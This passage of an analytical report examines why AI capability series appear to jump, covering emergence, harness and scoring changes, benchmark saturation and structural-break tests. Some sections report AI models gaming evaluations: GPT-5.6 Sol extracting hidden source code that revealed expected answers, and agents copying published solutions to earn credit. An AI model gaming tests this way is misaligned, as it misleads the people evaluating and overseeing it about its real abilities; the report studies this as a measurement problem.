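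Even without multi-step answers, whether a series speeds up can depend on the choice of scale. On the percentage scale, accuracy on three-digit addition rose by about 6 points per doubling of model size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 19 points per doubling between 13 and 175 billion. The ECI equation converts scores into capability on a different scale, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, the same three results give a gain per doubling of 1.9 in the first interval and 1.0 in the second (own arithmetic), so the rate of improvement roughly halved instead of tripling.

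Neither scale can show what happened between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy could have risen steadily over that range or all at once.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) made curves like the one for addition famous. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and they catalogued 137 examples. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the metric. For arithmetic, they replaced accuracy with token edit distance, which counts how many symbols in an answer need changing, and found that the GPT-3 models improved much more smoothly.

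They also pointed out that small tests can't detect early progress. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions (own arithmetic), so it will usually get the same score as a model that can't do the task at all.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had themselves found that the loss on a task usually improves smoothly even where accuracy jumps. But on some tasks, such as French–English translation and one about chemical elements, performance jumped even when scoring gave partial credit.

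Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance is a good measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Accuracy is the better metric for anyone who needs correct sums, but partial credit may be more useful for predicting when accuracy will rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that few metrics show emergence also depended on a strict threshold. They divided the range of scores across models by the median difference between neighbouring models, and counted only ratios above 100 as emergence. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The ratio for these scores is 8.5, although most people would call the increase from 20% to 90% a jump.

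Later work found jumps that are hard to attribute to the metric alone. Du and colleagues (2024) followed three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU and a Chinese equivalent, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and then rose abruptly. The jump remained when they scored the probabilities the models gave each answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, or a critical model size, the models began to learn the biographies. This transition also appeared in the loss, which has no cut-off between right and wrong.

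Sun and Wang (2025) seem to have found the opposite, with no sharp transition as models got larger on any of twelve benchmarks. They analysed 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 models on the six harder ones. But their statistical method fits smooth curves, and their data pool models from many developers. If each model family jumped at a different size, the pooled curve would be smooth for the same reason as the average over 40 staggered tasks. Their result is good evidence about the typical relationship between size and score, but little evidence about whether individual models jump.

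### Why a typical run can jump while the mean rises smoothly

Most studies of scaling train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

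At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some runs generalising well to the longer numbers and others failing. As model size increased, a larger share of runs succeeded, rather than every run improving a little. The mean therefore rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a failed run scores 5% and a successful one 95%. If the chance of success rises from 45% to 55%, the mean rises from 45.5% to 54.5%, while the most common score goes from 5% to 95% (own arithmetic). A researcher with one run per model size would probably see either no change or a leap of 90 points. In a similar experiment on counting, Zhao and colleagues found that two seeds with the same data and settings gave different results as models grew: one produced a sharp breakthrough and the other an almost straight line.

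The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the model's worst prediction in each answer, so all-or-nothing marking did not create them. No run succeeded below a minimum size. But some runs succeeded well below the size at which most did, so a single series may jump at a size far from the one at which the skill becomes learnable.

Training large models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers used two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset some of the final layers at random and trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around or above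 the 25% expected from guessing. The group near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the jump is mainly in the ability to give a valid answer rather than in knowledge. The resets also only simulate separate training runs, and runs of today's largest models may vary less.

If large models do vary in this way, a frontier series will select for lucky training runs as well as lucky scores. Suppose five developers each train a model with an independent 10% chance of acquiring some skill. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41%, and it rises to 83% if each model's chance is 30% (own arithmetic). In the second case, the skill would usually reach the frontier while the typical new model still lacked it.

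### Transitions that the training loss averages away

The point in a training run at which a model learns a skill is also partly random. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. For several simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, they looked for the first copy saved during training that ranked the correct next symbol highest.

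The probability that a model gave to the correct symbol stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints, which were typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of this jump varied greatly between seeds. Larger models jumped earlier on average. In the repetition task, all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some of the smaller models never did.

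The researchers used a single prompt for each task partly because the jump came at slightly different times for different prompts. Averaging over many prompts would spread it out, as averaging over tasks does.

They also found a likely cause. The jumps coincided with changes in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier symbols it uses for a prediction. When they copied the new attention patterns into the last version saved before the jump, that version could also do most of the task. This is stronger evidence for a real transition than any curve of scores, because it ties the jump to a specific change inside the model.

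In an artificial task, the researchers could see how such transitions combine into a loss curve. The model had to predict 16 binary digits, each calculated from three digits of the input. The overall loss had long plateaus with sudden drops. When they plotted the loss for each digit separately, they found that each drop occurred when the model learned the rule for one digit. Each rule accounts for a sixteenth of the loss that the model can eliminate, so the drops were still visible in the total. With 1,600 rules, each drop would be a hundred times smaller and the curve would look smooth (own arithmetic).

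A smooth loss can also hide a difference between two models. Elhady and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, trained Llama 2 further to improve its Basque, once with only Basque text and once with some English mixed in. The two versions reached almost the same loss on Basque text. But the mixed version's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never improved in this way.

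### When easy and hard questions cancel out

Some tasks in an average can get worse while others improve. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted the questions in MMLU into ten groups by difficulty and compared models of different sizes. As Berti and colleagues report, scores on hard questions fell and then rose as models got larger, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled at first, so the average barely moved until both turned upwards, when it rose sharply.

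These invented figures, for a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, have the same shape:

| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 55% | 20% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 62% | 33% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 74% | 46% | 60.0% |

Scores on both the easy and the hard questions change from the start, and scores on the hard questions are already recovering at size 3, before the average moves. Wu and Lo therefore made forecasts by fitting a separate curve to each group and combining the two. This predicted the jump better than fitting a single S-shaped curve to the average.

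The method needs results for individual questions, which benchmark reports often leave out. It also requires knowing which questions are hard, which the researchers inferred from past results. Most of their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where a weak model can score above zero by guessing and then do worse once it starts choosing plausible wrong answers. The same cancellation may be rarer on tasks such as programming, where guessing hardly helps.

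### Equal ratios of time are not equal gains

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it has a meaningful unit, but it depends on how human time relates to difficulty. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time humans need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others but could never go down. They fitted one curve for all 26 models.

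The result was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly increased. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

A flat stretch like this can create a jump in a model's horizon even when its ability grows steadily. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where each doubling adds only a quarter of a unit. If the model's ability grows by exactly one unit a year, its horizon goes from 30 seconds to 1 minute, 2 minutes, 32 minutes, 64 minutes and 128 minutes in successive years (own arithmetic).

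The new curve changed the estimates most for six models from around the time of GPT-4, whose time horizons were 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The researchers checked the fit by repeatedly leaving out some groups of related tasks and predicting the results on them from the rest. Both versions of their method predicted more accurately than the straight line on all twelve measures, but the difference was inconclusive for most individual models.

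METR's published chart does not contain a leap like the one in the example. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that isn't converted into human time. Once rescaled, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. So METR's straight line seems to have produced horizons that measure ability well but are slightly wrong as times in minutes. That is an advantage for detecting a change of pace, and the ability scores would be a safer choice for this than corrected horizons. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have other flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than those in the current set, where nobody can yet check it.

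### Does a smooth average rule out a general jump?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plans partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The paper's example of a large jump is a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete, and it states that AI progress does not appear to be this discontinuous. If this assumption holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and find most problems before the next generation arrives.

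Broad averages are reasonable evidence for this claim because it concerns capability in general. If half of the 40 tasks went from 5% to 95% between two models, the average would rise by 45 points, and no plausible amount of noise would hide that. Past data show no such leaps, which is evidence that very large general jumps did not occur. This is much weaker evidence against a jump in one dangerous skill, which might move the average by 2 points. Shah and colleagues' assumption does not rule out a jump of that kind.

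A test also can't measure improvement beyond its hardest questions. Indices such as the ECI reduce this problem by including harder benchmarks, but only if those benchmarks exist before the jump.

Gradual gains on short tasks can also have sudden practical effects. If a job has 50 steps and fails when any one of them goes wrong, raising a system's accuracy per step from 98% to 99.5% raises its chance of completing the job from 36% to 78% (own arithmetic). Its score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by 1.5 points. Employers might see the system as suddenly useful, while Shah and colleagues might reasonably reply that its capabilities had improved continuously. Whether their assumption gives enough warning therefore depends on testing long tasks as well as short ones.

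Finally, their assumption relates capability to inputs rather than to the dates used in a capability series. Shah and colleagues explicitly set no limit on how fast progress can be in calendar time, since AI systems that automate research could speed it up dramatically. A developer that trained its next model with a hundred times as much computing power could produce a jump on a chart of capability by release date without contradicting their assumption. Such a chart could also look smooth despite a jump relative to inputs, if a developer achieved an ordinary gain with far less computing power and research than before.

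## Changes in the test that show up as jumps in the score

A capability series can also jump when the models have not changed, because testers revise their scoring rules, run models with different software, replace faulty questions or run out of hard ones. In 2026, the largest of these effects equaled about a year and a half of ordinary progress.

### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) had to decide how to count cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The result depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

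| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that is 18 months of progress (own calculation).

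METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. Counting the attempts as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. That is a sensible judgment about one model, but a score that analysts interpret using the trend can't also be evidence that progress has stayed on that trend.

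A scoring rule can create a jump even if it never changes. If OpenAI trained a later version not to cheat, some of the attempts that METR now counts as failures would become honest successes, and the horizon would rise without any gain in skill.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one request to the next. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and its makers ran GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

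| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher at its lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. Changing the reasoning setting alone moved the Standard score by 45 points, so a series that keeps each model's best result also depends on how many settings the testers tried.

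Many press reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That reduces the rise from 92 points to 55, so about 40% of the apparent jump came from the harness (own arithmetic).

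The remaining 55 points are still a very large gain, and ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". But the step in a frontier series would be smaller, because Claude Opus 5 had already scored 30.2%. TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A specially built harness may handle part of the task itself, but this result makes it less likely that Astra crossed a threshold earlier models could not reach.

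Changing the harness can raise a score even when the model stays the same. The clearest evidence is OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in promoting settings that suit its products, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

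### New tasks, new curves and corrected answers

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, equivalent to about 18 days of progress at a four-month doubling time (own arithmetic). METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The trend changed more. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so growth looked about 26% faster on the new suite (own arithmetic).

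On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve of success against task length. The software had penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length and overstates the model's horizon. The same flattening understated the horizons of weak models, which fail most of the tasks. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

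Even without the mistake, the fitted curve can give a model a lower score for better results. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on very easy tasks had kept the curve shallow, and without them it could fall more steeply. A new model that improved only on easy tasks could therefore appear to have a shorter horizon than its predecessor.

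Joining values from different versions can distort a series even if each version is consistent. In the invented example below, the horizon doubles every four months, and the old version gives values 25% higher than the new one, as it would if the new version had made a 20% downward correction. The joined series uses the old version for the first two models and the new version for the rest (own arithmetic).

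| Month | Old version | New version | Joined series | Growth in joined series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 5.0 hours | – |
| 2 | 7.1 hours | 5.7 hours | 7.1 hours | 41% |
| 4 | 10.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 13% |
| 6 | 14.1 hours | 11.3 hours | 11.3 hours | 41% |
| 8 | 20.0 hours | 16.0 hours | 16.0 hours | 41% |

Progress seems to stall between months 2 and 4, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the joined values gives a doubling time of about five months instead of four. Switching in the other direction would produce a 77% jump in two months.

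Correcting an answer key, by contrast, changes strong models' scores more than weak ones'. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, which fixed errors in 42% of the problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. If every error had caused graders to reject the right answer, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version and gained 42 points from the correction. A model that scored 5% would have gained only about 4 points, assuming the errors were spread evenly (own arithmetic). This is an extreme case, since some errors may not have affected the marking.

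The best score on the hardest tier was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The correction can't explain most of a rise that large, but it could explain a sudden gain between two strong models if one was tested before the correction and the other after.

### When a model reaches the top of the suite

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated.

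Near the top, models with very different horizons get similar results. If two models had horizons of 100 and 1,000 hours, and their success rates fell with task length as gradually as those of Opus 4.6, they would succeed on a 20-hour task about 72% and 91% of the time. If the 31 tasks of eight hours or more average about 12 hours each, the stronger model would pass about five more of them. If each task is treated as a single independent pass or fail, the noise in that difference is about 2.7 tasks, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8. A tenfold jump, equivalent to more than a year of progress, would therefore be barely detectable (own arithmetic).

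Small differences in performance can also look like large jumps. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range through which the frontier moved in 2025. One reader replied that Opus 4.5 scored 75% overall and GPT-5 70%, but that Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. Another judged from the success rates by task length that Opus 4.5 was one or two months ahead of the trend, and thought that much of its apparent lead of four and a half months came from the curve fit.

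These problems are more serious for single models than for the long-run trend. A METR employee replied to the essay that other curves also give exponential growth. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the models' separate error bars suggest, because the models' results are correlated. Even so, METR sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

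The choice of tasks can matter much more than that. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR excluded them, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop equals about three months of progress (own arithmetic).

### Targeted training and exposed answers

Public tasks are a particular concern because developers can train for them, deliberately or by accident. *How to game the METR plot* notes that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public, and that a developer could buy training data for similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems. The model would really improve at those tasks, but its score would exaggerate how much it had improved in general.

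Ho and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be about equally hard, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were on average 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers reported, which is two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year (own calculation). Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, and the result was not statistically significant (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37).

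This is reassuring about the average model, but the test used only 19 benchmarks and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its average could also hide the effect of one developer training heavily for a few benchmarks.

Answers can also leak during the test. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of AI agents at work on 15 benchmarks. They used a language model to check whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it and whether it earned credit. On Frontier Science, agents succeeded in 494 of 960 attempts, but 331 of those successes relied on shortcuts, mostly finding the source paper and copying its solution. Counting only the successes without a detected shortcut lowers the pass rate from 51% to 17% (own arithmetic). Some of the agents that copied might have solved the problem anyway.

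In five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare the score obtained using a shortcut with the score when the shortcut was excluded. The differences ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest was on WildClawBench, where an empty submission had received full marks.

These five cases are the ones for which a comparison was available, and they are not typical of agent benchmarks. Five groups of records in the audit showed no shortcuts. For several other benchmarks, the researchers had selected suspicious records in advance, so the audit can't show how common shortcuts are in general. The detector also missed 9 of 38 cases of copying in a hand-labelled sample.

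The audit is compatible with Ho and colleagues' findings. Their comparison would miss shortcuts that inflate both groups of benchmarks equally, and it concerned capability estimates averaged over many benchmarks, while the five cases are individual tasks or small sets of tasks. Inflation also causes a jump only when it changes. If every model copies the same share of answers, the whole series is too high but its shape may be unaffected. Scores can rise suddenly when a new harness gives agents web search for the first time, because the agents can then find the answers online.

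### Separating a changed test from a changed model

The most direct check is to run old models under the new conditions. Subtracting a fixed amount for a new harness doesn't work, because some models gain more from it than others. At maximum reasoning effort, retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 36. On the log-odds scale, the gains were 1.4 and 3.7 (own calculation). The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra a restricted set, but the difference is large. ARC Prize has therefore decided to report results from both harnesses, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between them.

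When developers have withdrawn old models, analysts can't run them on a new version of the test, so they need models that were scored on both versions. METR keeps its results from Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 side by side, so anyone can compare the growth between the same two models on both suites. One shared model is too few, because the change in its score includes random variation between runs. The shared models also need to cover the whole range of ability. METR's correction to its fits raised the horizons of weak models but lowered those of strong ones, so an analyst who had compared only weak models would have expected the horizons of strong ones to rise too.

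Results for individual tasks can show where a jump comes from. The public tasks lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon, and METR found that a few machine-learning tasks caused almost all of that increase. On four of them, Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86% to 100%, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks that involve optimising a program or model. The evidence therefore points to a real improvement in a narrow skill, which had a large effect on the horizon because the suite was small.

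Reading what a model did can be just as useful. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff reviewed 160 replays by two models. Both had scored below 0.5%, so there was almost nothing to learn from the scores alone. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and by doing so it found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning.

Some shortcuts are invisible even in a full record. In one test by Shao and colleagues, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others. The data happened to list causes before their effects, and a program that relied on this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. Its code looked ordinary, but shuffling the variables and running it again would expose the shortcut.

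## Fitting trend lines with a break

Once analysts have ruled out a change in the test, they usually look for a jump by checking whether two straight lines, one before some date and one after it, fit the series better than a single line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even when nothing has changed, because their extra parameters can fit the noise. The main difficulty is deciding how much better the fit must be to indicate a jump.

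### One line against two

Suppose an index has these scores for quarters 0 to 9: 101, 101, 104, 107, 107, 110, 115, 117, 123 and 125. The invented trend behind them rises by 2 points a quarter until quarter 5 and by 4 points a quarter after that, and each score is within 1 point of the trend.

The analyst first fits one line by least squares, which means choosing the intercept and slope that minimise the sum of squared residuals (SSR). A residual is the vertical distance between a score and the line. The best single line rises by 2.8 points a quarter and has an SSR of 27.2. The analyst then divides the series at every admissible date, fits a line to each part and adds up the two SSRs. If each part must contain at least three scores, there are five ways to divide the series (own arithmetic):

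| Second line starts in | SSR of the two lines | Chow F |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter 3 | 13.5 | 3.1 |
| Quarter 4 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Quarter 5 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Quarter 6 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Quarter 7 | 12.6 | 3.5 |

The SSR is lowest with the break in quarter 4, which is slightly too early, but it is almost as low for quarters 5 and 6. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends plotting the SSR against the candidate break date. A sharp V suggests one strong break, while a flat bottom suggests a weak break or none. In Hansen's model of US GDP, the minimum was at the end of 1980 but was poorly defined. One standard method gave a 90% confidence interval of three years for the break date, and another gave an interval of thirty years.

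The last column of the table shows the Chow F statistic, named after the economist Gregory Chow. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

F = [(SSR₁ − SSR₂)/k] ÷ [SSR₂/(n − 2k)]

SSR₁ is the error of the single line, SSR₂ is the combined error of the two lines, n is the number of scores, and k is the number of parameters in each line, here 2 (the intercept and the slope). The numerator is the improvement per extra parameter, and the denominator estimates the variance of the remaining noise. If the second line fits only noise and the analyst fixed the date in advance, F is usually close to 1. For quarter 4, F is (20.8/2) ÷ (6.4/6) = 9.8.

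The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is another way to weigh fit against complexity:

BIC = n ln(SSR/n) + p ln n

Here p is the number of fitted parameters, and the model with the lower BIC is preferred. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds ln n for each parameter. A single line has two parameters. Two separate lines have five, counting the break date. In the example, the BIC is 14.6 for one line and 7.0 for two, so the model with the break is preferred (own arithmetic). BIC ranks models but does not provide a false positive rate. Simpler rules, such as Ho and colleagues' rule based on the ratio of the two slopes, do not provide one either.

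### Why searching for the date requires a higher threshold

If the analyst had chosen quarter 4 in advance, perhaps because a new training method came out then, an F of 9.8 would be fairly strong evidence of a break. With independent, normally distributed errors and no break, a value that high would occur 1.3% of the time. But the analyst picked quarter 4 because it had the largest F of five candidates, any of which could have had a large F by chance. The false positive rate could therefore be up to five times as high, or 6.4% (own arithmetic).

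The largest F over all admissible break dates is called sup-F, where "sup" is short for supremum. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the distribution of such maximum statistics in long series without a break. The usual theory doesn't apply because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break.

Andrews (2003), in a corrigendum of the same title, gives more accurate thresholds. Dividing them by k converts them to the F scale (own arithmetic). With two parameters and a break date fixed in advance, an F threshold of 3.0 gives a false positive rate of 5% in a long series. The threshold rises to 4.6 if the analyst searches the middle 20% of the series for a break, 5.9 for the middle 70%, and 6.4 for the middle 90%. To keep the overall rate at 5% when searching the middle 70%, the analyst has to test each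 date at a level of about 0.3%.

These thresholds can be badly wrong for short series. In the example, the F of 9.8 exceeds the 1% sup-F threshold of 7.8, so the break looks more certain after correcting for the search than before. The correction should make it look less certain, but the thresholds assume a very long series. Hansen warns that the test gives far too many false positives in small samples. He also notes that the thresholds require explanatory variables whose behaviour stays the same over time. In a trend line the explanatory variable is the date, which always increases, so even a long capability series doesn't meet this condition.

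A bootstrap replaces the table of critical values with a simulation of the whole procedure. The analyst fits a single line, shuffles or resamples its residuals, and adds them back to the line to create an artificial series without a break. The analyst then runs the full search for a break on this series and records the largest F. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as that of the real series. Because every artificial series goes through the same search, the p-value accounts for choosing the largest F from many candidate breaks.

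The correction can be large. In Hansen's seven-parameter GDP model, the asymptotic p-value was 0.008, while his version of the bootstrap, which generates random errors scaled to the residuals, gave 0.106. Kejriwal reports in *Bootstrap Procedures for Detecting Multiple Persistence Shifts in a Heteroskedastic Time Series* that simulations by Diebold and Chen (1996) also suggest that bootstrap versions of these tests control false positives better.

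A bootstrap p-value is only as reliable as the model of the noise behind it. O'Reilly and Whelan show in *Testing Parameter Stability* that the standard sup-F test reports too many breaks when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the errors varies, and they design a bootstrap for those cases. Simple resampling also removes any correlation between neighbouring errors. If a flawed benchmark raises every score for a year, the real series will contain a long run of high values that the resampled series rarely reproduce, and the p-value will be too low.

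Even a correct p-value shows only that a single straight line fits poorly. Zivot simulated a relationship whose slope drifted a little at each of 200 observations. The sup-F was very large, at 113, and the search put a break at observation 77, although there was no sudden change there. If progress follows a smooth parabola, fitting a separate line to each half removes 94% of the single line's squared error (own arithmetic). Analysts therefore have to fit curves as well to tell a break from gradual acceleration, as Epoch AI does in a comparison of eight candidates.

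### The minimum length of a segment

A line through two points fits them perfectly, so without a minimum segment length, an analyst could fit a separate line to the two newest models and reduce their errors to zero. Hansen and Zivot both give the usual recommendation to search for a break only between 15% and 85% of the way through the series. With evenly spaced data over five years, this excludes the first and last nine months.

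In a frontier series, segments with the same number of models can cover very different lengths of time. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro set three successive records within 71 days in 2025. The published intervals imply an error of roughly 1 point in each score, which gives the slope of a line through these three a standard error of about 7 points a year (own arithmetic), half the frontier's normal growth rate. A rule that requires only three models would allow this segment, even though its slope is too imprecise to mean much.

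A longer minimum segment length makes the slopes more reliable but rules out short-lived changes. Describing a four-month burst of progress takes two breaks, one at each end. If every segment must last at least nine months, the breaks can't be placed that close together. A search for one break will either treat the extra progress as noise or, if the gain lasted, fit it as a step.

The minimum also excludes the most recent changes, often the ones people care about most. A jump two months ago can distort the fitted lines, but the search can't place a break there. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* proposes tests that can in principle detect a break anywhere, given enough data. Hansen describes a test by Andrews for the end of a series, which checks whether the latest few observations fit the old relationship unusually badly compared with earlier groups of the same size.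 With 14 earlier models and groups of three, there are only 12 comparisons, so the p-value can change only in steps of about 0.08 (own arithmetic).

Economists have long had trouble identifying recent breaks in productivity statistics. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* looked for a slowdown since 1990 and found that conclusions varied considerably from year to year because agencies revised the data and more observations accumulated after each supposed break. Epoch AI's method also revises old scores when new results come in, so a claim about a recent break in the ECI could be unstable for the same two reasons.

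### More than one break

The same approach works for several breaks, but the number of combinations grows quickly, because two breaks require a search over pairs of dates and three over triples. Hansen reports that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed an algorithm whose running time grows only with the square of the number of observations, however many breaks there are. This is possible because many combinations share segments. With 17 models and at least three in each segment, there are only 120 possible segments (own arithmetic), so a computer can fit each one once and then look for the best combination.

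An analyst can also find one break, split the series there and search each part again. If a long series has two breaks, a search for a single break will usually find one of them. In a short series, two changes in opposite directions, such as the start and end of a brief rise in level, can make each other hard to find with a model that allows only one break.

Computing power rarely limits how many breaks can be fitted to a capability series. A series of 17 models would allow up to four breaks, but the five lines and four break dates have 14 parameters, which leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

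### Joined lines can turn a step into an acceleration

So far the two lines have been separate, so the second can start above or below the end of the first. The gap between them represents a step, and the difference in slope represents an acceleration. Many analysts instead use joined lines, which meet at the break:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, t is the date, τ is the break date, a and b are the intercept and slope of the old trend, and c is the change in slope. This model can't represent a step, so it fits any step as faster growth.

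The size of the error is easy to derive when the old line is known and the analyst puts the break exactly at the step. Let s be the time since then. For T years, the scores lie δ points above the old trend, while the joined line can only rise above it gradually, by cs. If the scores are evenly spread, the squared error is smallest when

∫₀ᵀ s(δ − cs) ds = 0

This gives δT²/2 = cT³/3, and so

c = 3δ/(2T)

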